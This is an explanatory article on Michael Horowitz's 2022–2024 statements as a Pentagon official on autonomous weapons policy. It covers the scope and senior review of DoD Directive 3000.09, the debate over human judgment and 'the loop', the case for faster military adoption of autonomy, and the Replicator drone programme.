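# Michael Horowitz's public statements on military AI as a Pentagon official, 2022–2024

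## What office did Horowitz hold, and what record of his statements exists?

Michael C. Horowitz is an American political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how armed forces adopt new technology. His 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* introduced "adoption capacity", a military's ability to put new technologies and tactics to use. He worked on military AI policy at the US Department of Defense from April 2022 to August 2024, where he ran the office that handled the January 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. In speeches, interviews and panels, he explained that policy, argued for faster adoption of autonomous systems and promoted a non-binding international declaration on military AI. He spoke as an official, so the weight of each remark depends on his post at the time and on who recorded it.

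### His posts and his offices

Horowitz's curriculum vitae on the University of Pennsylvania website (2024) lists two Pentagon posts under a single date range, April 2022 to August 2024. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapons policymaker departs for academia* reports that he became the first director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office in 2022 and the first Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Force Development and Emerging Capabilities in July 2023. The story is dated 9 August 2024 and reports that he announced on Friday that the previous day had been his last, so he left on 8 August. The author note under a later University of Pennsylvania interview, *The Australia-UK-U.S. (AUKUS) Security Agreement*, gives him the deputy assistant secretary title for all of 2022 to 2024, which is wrong for roughly the first fifteen months.

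He therefore held the lower post when he made all his statements before July 2023, including those during the revision of the directive and at the briefing on its release. His statements since 8 August 2024 are private views. They include *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), his May 2025 article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, and interviews such as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, which he gave as a professor and a Council fellow.

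Colin Kahl, then the under secretary of defense for policy, created the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. It was part of the civilian staff that turns national strategy into guidance for the armed forces, and it covered AI and autonomy, hypersonic missiles, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and biotechnology. In May 2022 Inside Defense reported that Horowitz answered to Mara Karlin, the assistant secretary for strategy, plans and capabilities, and that the office would also lead the policy staff's diplomacy on new technology. Horowitz said its top priority was getting such technologies into the department's strategy, plans and budgets. In a Pentagon news story quoted in Air Force Times' *Time is now to reconsider autonomous weapons rules, Horowitz says* (2022), he explained that the office also managed policy for weapons that need extra scrutiny before approval.

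The 2023 merger of his office with the Force Development Office gave Horowitz a role in the budget. The Force Development Office led the policy staff's part in the yearly budget process and in the Defense Planning Guidance, a classified document that guides the services' planning. Horowitz explained the merger in *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), an interview held and published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He said much of the work on new technologies had turned out to be about fitting them into the future force, so it made sense for one office to do both. In October 2023 the merged office also took over day-to-day management of AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Breaking Defense's *P-8 ‘trilateral algorithm’ to hit field this year* (2024).

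Horowitz's office was separate from the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). At CSIS he said the CDAO was in charge of speeding up the use of AI across the department, while the policy staff led on what the AI was for, how it served the National Defense Strategy and how it fitted with the rest of the US government. He acknowledged that the two often worked together on the same issue. The directive divides weapons work similarly. The CDAO monitors AI capabilities and issues guidance on testing them, and the under secretary for policy oversees the rules and receives requests for approval.

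### Directive 3000.09

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ash Carter signed the original directive in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved the revision that took effect on 25 January 2023. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) mainly distinguishes weapons by who picks the target. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if a person is watching and can override it.

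A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. The software may still do things such as track possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer the munition at the end of its flight. A missile that an operator sends against one column of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous, because a particular formation is a specific target group. A missile that searches an area for any tank of a given model is autonomous, because a model is not a specific target group, even though a human chose the area, the model and the moment of launch.

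Weapons of both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The glossary does not define "appropriate", and most of the standard's content comes from the directive's related requirements. Designers must build a system to finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended and, if it cannot, to break off or ask the operator for input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and switch functions on and off. Testing must be realistic and include adversaries who adapt. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. Many people believe it does, and Horowitz set out to correct that misreading.

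On top of this, some autonomous weapons need senior review, which happens twice:

- **Before formal development**, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They check a design and a set of plans: whether the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to non-targets, whether adequate tests are planned, and whether a preliminary legal review is complete.
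- **Before fielding**, meaning operational use rather than tests or exercises, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the research under secretary. The three officials now check results, among them test performance, operator training, a full legal review, and proof that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

A major change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions or targets can send it back through both stages. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Requests go to the under secretary for policy, marked for the attention of the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. As director, Horowitz ran the process but had no vote in it.

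Four categories of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, and that select only materiel targets (equipment, as opposed to people);
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by selecting only materiel targets;
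- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel targets.

These weapons still go through testing, legal review and the ordinary acquisition process. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines or unarmed drones. Breaking Defense quoted Horowitz telling reporters in January 2023 that it also does not cover early science and technology work. The review went almost unused in its first decade. In May 2022 he confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022).

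The 2023 revision was due because the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. It made three main changes. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI must now follow the department's responsible AI strategy and its earlier AI ethical principles of 2020, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group helps the senior reviewers and advises the services on whether a weapon needs review. The revision also updated the list of offices, because two officials had replaced the single under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics named in the 2012 text, and the CDAO had not existed then. Horowitz called the result "not a major policy change" in Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role*. Human Rights Watch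 (2023), which campaigns against such weapons, agreed that the new text did not radically change the old one, but objected to this because it thought the policy inadequate to the ethical and legal risks.

### Where he spoke, and how good the record is

Horowitz was on the programme of the Defense One Tech Summit, an annual conference of the defence news site Defense One, in three successive years. The 2022 summit ran online from 13 to 17 June, according to GovExec's *Top Military, Government, Cybersecurity, Technology and Intelligence Leaders Discuss the Future* (2022). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon identifies early focus areas for autonomous weapons policy update* dates his talk to the Thursday, 16 June. In *DOD committed to ethical use of artificial intelligence*, Clark (2023) reported for the Pentagon's news service on a panel in Washington on 15 June 2023, but did not name the host. The panel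 was almost certainly a session of the next summit, because Defense One's agenda lists Horowitz as a speaker and includes a panel whose title matches the subject Clark gives nearly word for word.

| Date | Venue | Subject | Post | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2022 | Nexus 22 symposium, National Press Club, Washington | "Responsible speed"; prospects for revising the directive | Director | Press quotations in several outlets; video replay |
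| 24 May 2022 | Interview with Breaking Defense | The coming revision | Director | Press quotations |
| 27 May 2022 (published) | Pentagon news story | Mission of the new office | Director | Pentagon news summary |
| 16 June 2022 | Defense One Tech Summit, online | Starting points for the revision | Director | Press quotations |
| 25 January 2023 | Briefing for reporters | The revised directive | Director | Press quotations |
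| 22 February 2023 | Institute for Security and Technology | The directive and new technology | Director | Event description only |
| April 2023 | Sydney Dialogue | Technology and geopolitics | Director | Published opening remarks |
| 15 June 2023 | Defense One Tech Summit, Washington | Rules for emerging technology | Director | Pentagon news summary |
| 9 January 2024 | CSIS, Washington | AI and autonomy policy | Deputy assistant secretary | Full transcript and video |
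| May 2024 | Interview with Breaking Defense | AUKUS technology projects | Deputy assistant secretary | Press quotations |
| 18 June 2024 | Defense One Tech Summit | Fielding cheap drones faster | Deputy assistant secretary | Agenda only |

The CSIS transcript is the best of these records because it preserves the questions, hesitations and qualifications. Its errors, such as "Duty Directive" for "DoD Directive", are harmless. The Sydney text is also reliable for wording, but it contains only a short opening statement, not the panel discussion that followed. The Sydney Dialogue's *Global Technology Trends* offers a recording of the session.

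Press reports are good evidence for the words they quote and weaker evidence for the sentences around them. Breaking Defense reported of the January 2023 briefing that senior review would "come in the form of" the new working group. Horowitz's own words, a few lines later, contradict this. He said that the group gathers information and the senior officials still decide, which is consistent with the directive. His Nexus 22 talk is better documented than most of his statements to the press because several reporters covered it. "Responsible speed" appears in Breaking Defense's *‘Responsible speed’* (2022) as well as in Inside Defense, FedScoop and Air Force Times, and Applied Intuition's *Nexus 22* page has a replay. The interview of 24 May 2022, Breaking Defense's *Updated autonomous weapons rules coming for the Pentagon*, has no second source.

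Pentagon news summaries need more caution, because the department is reporting on itself. Clark's summary of the CSIS event, *DOD increases AI capacity through strategy, alignment*, opens with a senior official saying that the department is "making leaps" in fielding new technology. In the transcript, Horowitz said that its capacity to adopt AI and autonomy "is improving, but we have more work to do, frankly". The summaries can also leave it unclear who is speaking. The Pentagon's story on the revised directive, reposted as ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), quotes an unnamed official who called the update "a clarification, not a major change". Horowitz told reporters something very close to this the same day, but that is not enough to attribute the quote to him.

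No usable record exists of what he said at two of the events. IST's *Under Control* (2023) describes the February 2023 conversation in a few general lines, and Defense One's agenda for June 2024 shows only that the organisers expected him.

Even a perfect transcript would not fully show what Horowitz himself thought, because a serving official speaks for the department. He mostly said "we". When Breaking Defense asked him in 2024 about US arms-export rules, he referred the question to the State Department. At CSIS he resisted speculating about what autonomous weapons in Ukraine would mean, saying he was not a lawyer. Later in the same answer he said he was putting on his "outside hat" and spoke briefly as a scholar about how quickly both sides in that war were adapting their technology. He rarely marked the switch so clearly, so it is safest to read his statements in office as evidence of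 what the Pentagon was prepared to say in public.

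## What did he say people misunderstand about Directive 3000.09?

Horowitz's view of the directive barely changed between 2022 and 2025. He thought the policy was sound and that people inside and outside the Pentagon misread it. In office, he said politely that its language needed to be clearer. Nine months after leaving, he published a list of myths about the directive.

### From "remains sound" to "killer robots in the basement"

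On 24 May 2022 Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the directive's fundamental approach "remains sound", though some clarifications might help. The same article illustrated the misunderstanding by reporting that the US military operated no weapon that met the directive's definition of autonomous. The Navy has had one since 1980, the Phalanx, a ship-defence gun that can fire on incoming missiles by itself.

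Senior officers made a different mistake. Gregory Allen, who later interviewed Horowitz at CSIS, collected examples in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022). In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who set requirements for counter-drone weapons, said existing policy required a person to authorise the engagement. Two months later General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said much the same about using lethal force against people. Allen wrote that no Pentagon policy contained such a rule. He found Pelini's error remarkable because the directive explicitly exempted some uses that Pelini thought it forbade.

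Horowitz said at CSIS in 2024 that people outside the department thought it was "maybe building killer robots in the basement", while some inside thought the directive banned autonomous weapons with certain features, or altogether. He called the directive's revision "mostly a good governance move". In January 2023 he had told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", and Breaking Defense quoted him as wanting "a common understanding both inside and outside the Pentagon".

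The evidence for confusion inside the department is good. Allen named the officers, and Lawfare, a website on national security law, also described a widespread belief that the directive was a ban. The remark about outsiders is closer to caricature. Human Rights Watch, one of the best-known critics, read the text correctly in 2023 when it complained that the directive allows these weapons if senior officials approve them.

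### The three myths against the text

In a May 2025 article, Horowitz listed three false beliefs about the directive: that it bans autonomous weapons, requires a human in the loop, and limits research, experiments and prototypes. He argued that these beliefs hold back adoption because people avoid autonomy for fear of bureaucracy. He did not name a programme that this fear had stopped.

He is right that there is no ban. The original 2012 text let senior officials approve weapons outside the exempt categories, and the 2023 revision still does. But officials can also refuse, and a flow chart in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) includes the outcome "Do not develop or field the system." Horowitz noted that a weapon unable to comply with international humanitarian law would fail its legal review. He overstated the exemptions, however, when he wrote that non-lethal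 systems escape senior review. The text exempts them only if they use non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

Horowitz is also right that the directive does not require a human in the loop. The phrase does not appear in the text, and the definitions rule out such a requirement. The directive sets out how to approve weapons that select their own targets, so it cannot also require an operator to approve every engagement. The exemptions are a likely source of the confusion. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, and a programme manager could easily conclude that they are the only kind allowed.

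Horowitz overstated his point about research when he wrote that "nothing in the directive" regulates research and development, experimentation or prototyping. The directive applies to the design, development and testing of autonomous weapons. It also puts the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of research priorities and minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and it requires the services to develop experimentation strategies.

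He could safely have said that early research needs no senior approval. For major programmes, the first review comes before Milestone B, the decision that starts full engineering development. For other programmes, it comes after the preliminary design review. Prototypes are not always exempt, because the second review covers any prototype that a service puts into operational use.

### Human judgment without a human in the loop

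Horowitz proposed dropping talk of humans "in", "on" or "out of" the loop because "loop" has two meanings. It can mean that a person approves or supervises the particular shot (a tactical loop), or that a person authorises force, approves the mission and sends the weapon out (an operational loop). He thinks there is always an operational loop, and that many ordinary weapons lack a tactical one. He uses "appropriate human judgment" to mean an informed decision, made before the use of force by someone who is accountable for it.

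He worked through four cases. The Phalanx is real and the other three are hypothetical.

| Weapon | What people decide, and when | What the weapon does by itself | Can anyone intervene afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx ship-defence gun | A commander authorises its use to protect the ship. An operator switches on automatic mode when there are too many threats for a person to track. | Selects and fires on incoming threats | Yes, if it meets the terms of its exemption, which requires operator supervision |
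| Air-to-air missile with an AI seeker | A commander authorises the use of force. An operator launches the missile. | Turns on its seeker, identifies a target by computer vision and destroys it | No |
| Second-generation uncrewed combat aircraft | A commander authorises force and assigns the aircraft to a mission against enemy bombers. | Identifies bombers and launches missiles at them | He did not specify |
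| Autonomous tank | He expected "a large degree of human oversight" and narrow missions, but did not say who would approve a shot. | He did not specify | Probably, given the oversight he expected |

The missile example is his best argument against loop language, because people already accept weapons like it. He compared the missile with today's AIM-120 air-to-air missile and said the only difference was a smarter seeker. In March 2026 he gave Schneider a starker version in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk. In that version, a pilot fires a missile at what he believes is an enemy radar. The missile turns on its seeker in flight, finds the radar and destroys it, and no one can call it back if the radar is on the roof of a school. Militaries have used such weapons since the 1980s.

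The comparison leaves out the directive's distinction between a particular group of targets and a general type of target. A missile fired at one flight of enemy aircraft is semi-autonomous if tactics make it likely that the seeker will detect only those aircraft. A missile that searches for any aircraft of a given model is autonomous. The pilot presses the same button in both cases, but a person has chosen the target only in the first. Horowitz describes a missile that goes to "look for a target", which suggests the second.

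The combat aircraft is the hardest case for his account. The Air Force is developing uncrewed jets, called collaborative combat aircraft, to fly alongside piloted ones, with a human pilot overseeing their use of force. In the second generation Horowitz described, that pilot no longer has to approve the attack. The Phalanx and the missile each have a commander and an operator who acts shortly before the weapon does, but the only human decision he described in this case is the commander's, made before anyone knows which bombers the aircraft will meet. He relied on prior testing to show that the software can recognise the right targets, and on the commander's accountability for the result. That fits the directive's wording, but it involves much less human judgment than an operator exercises when watching a radar screen and flipping a switch.

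He was most cautious about the tank, because ground combat involves so many different circumstances and targets. His rule of thumb was that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to justify autonomy. Software that recognises ships or planes is easier to prove reliable than software that must judge whether a particular person is a combatant. These are limits of current technology. The directive itself would allow an autonomous tank that passed its tests and reviews.

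### The argument over "appropriate" and "control"

Much therefore depends on the word "appropriate". Human Rights Watch objected in 2023 that the directive explains neither what level of judgment is appropriate nor who decides. It is right about the level but only half right about who decides, because the three reviewing officials decide for weapons that go through senior review. However, the directive gives them no standard to apply, and the public does not see their decisions.

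The group also objected that the revision removed the word "control" from several passages. For example, the 2012 text aimed to prevent failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", and the revision cut that phrase. An unnamed Pentagon official told campaigners the change was for technical accuracy, because people kept asking how control differed from judgment. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because the word covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. The group also noted that the 2012 procedures were meant to "ensure" that systems were robust, while testing under the new text need only give "sufficient confidence".

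It also warned, less convincingly, that a new definition of "unintended engagement" could ignore harm to civilians from strikes on intended targets. It quoted only the first part of the definition, which goes on to include unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

Horowitz argued that "meaningful human control", the standard campaigners want, implies a level of supervision that many existing precision-guided weapons do not meet, let alone unguided ones. Nobody controls an artillery shell after it is fired. His objection is strong if control means being able to intervene until impact, but much weaker if it can also mean limiting in advance what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. The directive itself requires limits on time and area, and some governments use the phrase in this looser sense. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional military writing, British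 defence doctrine refers to meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement", which is close to the American standard.

His later remarks point to a more serious difficulty. He told Schneider that he worried less about rogue drone swarms than about senior leaders trusting AI tools too much in making decisions. He had in mind systems such as Maven Smart System, a dashboard that combines intelligence for commanders and may come to recommend courses of action. In the combat aircraft case, the commander's decision is the only human judgment he described. If the commander decides by accepting a machine's recommendation, that safeguard may be weak even though an accountable person has formally authorised the attack.

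### How heavy is senior review, and has anyone used it?

Horowitz described the review very differently in 2024 and 2025. At CSIS in 2024, Allen joked that it was really an "astonishingly senior review process". Horowitz agreed that getting several under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs to approve a weapon twice was "a huge bureaucratic lift", and cited this as proof that the department took safety seriously. According to the 2025 article, the same reviews "use a simple checklist, based on rules that already exist", and place no "undue burden" on a service that wants an autonomous weapon.

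The two descriptions can be partly reconciled. The reviewers verify seven points at each stage, but a weapons programme must do much of this work anyway, including testing, cybersecurity and legal review. The extra burden is mostly getting the approvals, since each of the three officials can block a weapon. Still, the process is more than a "simple checklist", because reviewers must judge whether a design adequately "accounts for risks to non-targets" and whether human involvement is appropriate. Horowitz was reassuring people worried about safety in 2024 and encouraging the services to build in 2025. Insiders who expect a bureaucratic struggle are not simply believing a myth, since he had himself confirmed that there is one.

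The revision probably did make the process easier to follow. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, which advocates limits on weapons, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the old version was more ambiguous and that the new one was meant to tell project managers that they can go ahead if they meet its criteria.

It is unclear whether any weapon has been through the full review. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that none had needed to, and according to Horowitz in FedScoop, that was still true in May 2022. Allen took the lack of reviews as evidence that the process was demanding, but there may equally have been none because people believed such weapons were banned, or because few or no weapons fell outside the exemptions.

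After the revision, officials would not give details about weapon reviews. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Horowitz, asked at a conference that summer, described the new working group as a clearing house for developers unsure whether they needed a review. He said there were "lots of conversations" about different systems but would not discuss any of them. In August 2023 another senior official went further, saying "We have started that process," but added that the details were classified.

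That is decent evidence that at least one review had begun by August 2023, but it does not show that any weapon had passed. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as saying little about how it applies the directive. Congress may know more, because a law for fiscal year 2025 requires the Pentagon to report to the defence committees every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

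### The directive in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which told the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, so the January 2023 version remains the latest public one. The directive could still have changed, because the department must notify the defence committees of changes within 30 days but need not make that notice public. Meanwhile the department has been setting up a new Autonomous Warfare Command, and a memo set near-term deadlines for that work (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2 December 2026).

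The order alarmed some in Congress. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk. He asked what the department would do if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had already moved to put much of the current policy into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, would codify senior review and spell out "appropriate levels of human judgment". Systems would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, and keep records of how they selected targets. This would partly meet Human Rights Watch's objection. Read literally, it could also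 rule out Horowitz's AI-guided missile, which nobody can overrule after launch. Later in June, the bill had not reached the Senate floor.

Horowitz was calmer about the rewrite. In June he told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he was not very worried because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but that Congress could usefully write the human role in decisions about force into law. He had given Schneider part of his reasoning in March, when he said that what keeps people involved on the battlefield "has nothing to do with" the directive and comes from separate policy on the use of force and from international humanitarian law. This is mostly right about how commanders use weapons, although the directive also tells them to follow the law of war and to use each weapon as approved. It is less reassuring about design, because the directive requires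 engineers to build weapons that allow for human judgment, and a rewrite could weaken that requirement.

His confidence also depends on the Pentagon following its own rules. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that the Pentagon probably will not uphold meaningful safeguards, citing its rejection in February of limits that the AI company Anthropic had placed on military use of its models, including one that ruled out fully autonomous weapons. When Schneider raised a similar doubt about whether the law would restrain the department, Horowitz answered that this would be a reason not to do business with the Pentagon at all, rather than an argument about autonomous weapons in particular. He also complained that nobody knew what Anthropic meant by "fully autonomous weapons", though he had used nearly the same phrase in the heading of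 the first myth in his 2025 article.

The misreading about the loop has persisted. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, an operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive contains no such statement. The official may have meant only that a person is always responsible, since in the same reply the official placed responsibility on the operator and the chain of command. If so, the official repeated the confusion between tactical and operational loops that Horowitz had asked officials a year earlier to stop spreading.

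## Why did he want the military to adopt autonomy faster?

Horowitz wanted to correct misreadings of the directive partly because he thought they slowed the Pentagon down. He made the official case for faster adoption mainly at CSIS in January 2024. He explained much of his reasoning later, as a private citizen, in an autumn 2025 interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are We Ready?* series.

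### Cheap, accurate and numerous

At CSIS he compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine. He meant that it is a general-purpose technology and that many of its military uses are dull. His example was the Army using AI to gather files for its promotion boards, so that people could spend more time judging the candidates. Closer to the battlefield, he mentioned surveillance and tools that combine information to give senior leaders more time to decide. That matches how the department was using AI then. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported more than 800 unclassified AI projects, many still in testing, and quoted the robotics researcher Missy Cummings as saying that the department's AI "augments people".

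Speed matters because companies develop general-purpose technologies like AI for commercial markets, where rivals can get them too. Horowitz told the Council on Foreign Relations that moving first gives the biggest advantage when a technology is expensive and only militaries would build it, as with stealth aircraft. He expected the advantage in AI to go to whoever used it best. Prussia, for example, beat France in 1870 with railways, rifles and the telegraph, none of which it had invented.

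His case for cheap autonomous weapons depends much less on advanced AI. He said nobody needs ChatGPT to launch a precision weapon. At CSIS, he said militaries used to think they had to choose between precision and mass, but now often need "precise mass", meaning both accuracy and large numbers. He later attributed the change to AI and autonomy, the worldwide spread of fifty-year-old guidance technology, and commercial manufacturing.

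In the Second World War, a dozen bombers might each drop dozens of bombs to destroy one factory. Precision guidance eventually let the United States aim a single weapon at a single window, but its forces became smaller and more expensive, and Horowitz thought they would soon run out of weapons in a large war. Meanwhile, the Houthis in Yemen were firing drones that cost $20,000 to $50,000 at American ships, and the Navy was stopping them with $2 million missiles, which cost 40 to 100 times as much.

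Those prices show why being on the expensive side is a problem, but not that the United States can get onto the cheap side. According to Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting*, the Switchblade 600, an attack drone the Pentagon chose for its mass-drone programme, costs well over $100,000, while Ukrainian drones for the same purpose can cost as little as $300. The comparison is rough because drones for a war in the Pacific need much longer range, but the need for range is also one reason American drones may never be as cheap as Ukrainian ones.

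### Jamming

A remotely piloted drone needs a link to its pilot, and an enemy can jam that link. At CSIS, Gregory Allen said a drone with a jammed link is either useless or autonomous. Horowitz answered "Exactly", though moments earlier he had called autonomy only one way a military might respond.

His more cautious wording was better, because jamming has remedies other than autonomy. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* describes how Ukrainian forces went back to controlling some drones by wire. Wire is little help across hundreds of miles of ocean, however, so the jamming argument is stronger for a war with China, the Pentagon's main planning concern, than for the war in Ukraine, which he used to illustrate it.

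Jamming also justifies less autonomy than Allen's two options suggest. If an operator picks a tank, the link fails in the last mile, and the drone steers itself to that tank, the directive would class the drone as semi-autonomous. A military needs an autonomous weapon only if the link is likely to fail before anyone can pick the target. Horowitz did not draw this distinction at CSIS. In the later interview, he said jamming makes more autonomy in weapons "in some ways" inevitable.

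The Belfer Center agreed that defending Taiwan would require fully autonomous weapons, but estimated that they were at least five years from operational maturity. It also thought American leaders would be unlikely to use them against a blockade, which it considered China's most likely strategy. The estimate is about two years old and concerns weapons that carry out whole missions alone, a narrower category than the directive defines. The report also found that drones in Ukraine had become less effective since late summer 2024 as jamming and other defences improved. That makes autonomy more urgent, as Horowitz argued, but it also means that deploying large numbers of drones achieves less than it did.

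### "Responsible speed"

At Nexus 22, Horowitz saw the challenge of the next decade as keeping the strong parts of the directive and other AI policies while adopting the technology faster, according to FedScoop. At CSIS he went further and argued that these two goals mostly coincide. He said that a weapon that is not safe and predictable "doesn't work", that commanders need to trust what they use, and that nobody cares more than the Pentagon whether its weapons work. On this view, testing and senior review help to get a weapon into use.

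There is decent evidence for part of Horowitz's argument. Responsible Statecraft reported that a software glitch caused autonomous drone boats to collide during a test off California in summer 2025, and that the Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million. In that case, unreliable software slowed adoption, much as he would have predicted. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that leading companies get complex products to market quickly by testing them repeatedly during development. It concluded that the Pentagon could buy weapons faster by doing more of this testing.

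But the claim that commanders will not use an unpredictable weapon assumes that they can recognise one. Commanders who trust a weapon too much will use it whether or not it is safe, and Horowitz himself worried about people trusting AI too much, a concern he also raised with the Council on Foreign Relations.

A commander's incentive to reject a faulty weapon also depends on whom it endangers. Commanders have strong reason to reject a drone that misses its targets or attacks friendly troops, but less reason to reject one that usually works and occasionally mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one. Legal review and realistic testing should catch that problem, but then the rules are protecting civilians, rather than the military's interest in weapons that work.

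Testing also takes time. Horowitz conceded in the same interview that a military can take more risk in developing and fielding cheap systems because it will soon replace them. This is sensible if failure means losing a drone, but the drone's price is irrelevant if failure means striking the wrong people.

William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, told Responsible Statecraft that the real question was how to test new technologies adequately before buying them in bulk. Since Horowitz left, the Pentagon has reduced independent oversight of weapons testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office responsible to cut its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The number had risen to 45 by September, but the number of programmes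 on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year. In November Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that, according to staff, the cuts made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The report does not confirm a case of this, and its findings concern weapons in general. Still, the cuts are a reason not to rely on the Pentagon's self-interest to protect testing. Horowitz did want more money for testing. He said that the funds for evaluating AI in the 2025 budget law had been on his wish list when he was in office.

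### Adoption capacity

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz argued that whether a military adopts an innovation depends on how much it costs and how much the organisation has to change. When Allen asked him at CSIS to apply this to the Pentagon, he based his claim that its capacity was improving on research spending, experiments and new institutions. The research and development budget for fiscal year 2023 was the largest in history. The department had also started something new at each stage between the laboratory and the battlefield:

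- the Office of Strategic Capital, to work better with companies;
- the CDAO;
- a direct line to the defence secretary for the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings in commercial technology;
- a rapid experimentation programme, meant to get prototypes across one of the "valleys of death" where projects stall before anyone buys them;
- acquisition "pathfinders", to work out how to buy software as well as hardware.

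Horowitz said these inputs were starting to pay off, but in that answer he did not name a system that troops had received because of them. He was less positive after leaving the Pentagon. Asked to grade its progress in 2025, he gave it "maybe like a C+ to B-" and said the shift was hard after forty years of spending most of the budget on small numbers of very expensive systems.

### Replicator

The Replicator programme is a better test of adoption, because it had a target and a deadline. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced it on 28 August 2023 to field thousands of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. DIU led it, and Horowitz's office helped identify suitable systems and check that they fitted a defence strategy focused on China. He described Replicator as "about a process as much as anything else", a way to show that the department could field new technology quickly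 and in quantity. On 9 January 2024 he said it was on track.

That was less than five months after the launch, and the Pentagon did not unveil the first systems until May. The analyst Bill Greenwalt was closer to the truth. He had already told a House hearing that the acquisition system could meet such a timetable only in very limited circumstances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

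The best public account of deliveries comes from T.S. Allen, who ran the first phase of Replicator. (He is not the Gregory Allen of the CSIS interview.) At an event recorded in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), he said the team had delivered hundreds of drones by the time he left that summer and had thousands more on contract. He called this "sort of mission accomplished". The Congressional Research Service also reports hundreds, but its source is one former official, probably Allen. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) reports that several current and former officials gave the same impression, though the Pentagon would not provide figures.

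The programme therefore almost certainly missed its August 2025 target. The total is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025), so nobody outside the government can say exactly how far short it fell. The DOD Office of Inspector General has also not released a public version of its *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025), which examined whether the first systems met the needs of commanders in the Pacific.

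Former officials disagree about whether money was the problem. Horowitz said he had argued for ten times the funding, or about $5 billion a year. Aditi Kumar, DIU's former principal deputy director, said at Brookings that the team had not thought it needed a bigger overall budget, and she saw the department's difficulty with innovation as mainly cultural. She also said it had knowingly bet on some unproven products. The Wall Street Journal's findings, as Responsible Statecraft summarises them, fit both accounts. Some systems were too expensive or slow to make in quantity, but more money would not have quickly fixed others that were unreliable, or that were unfinished or only a concept when the Pentagon chose them.

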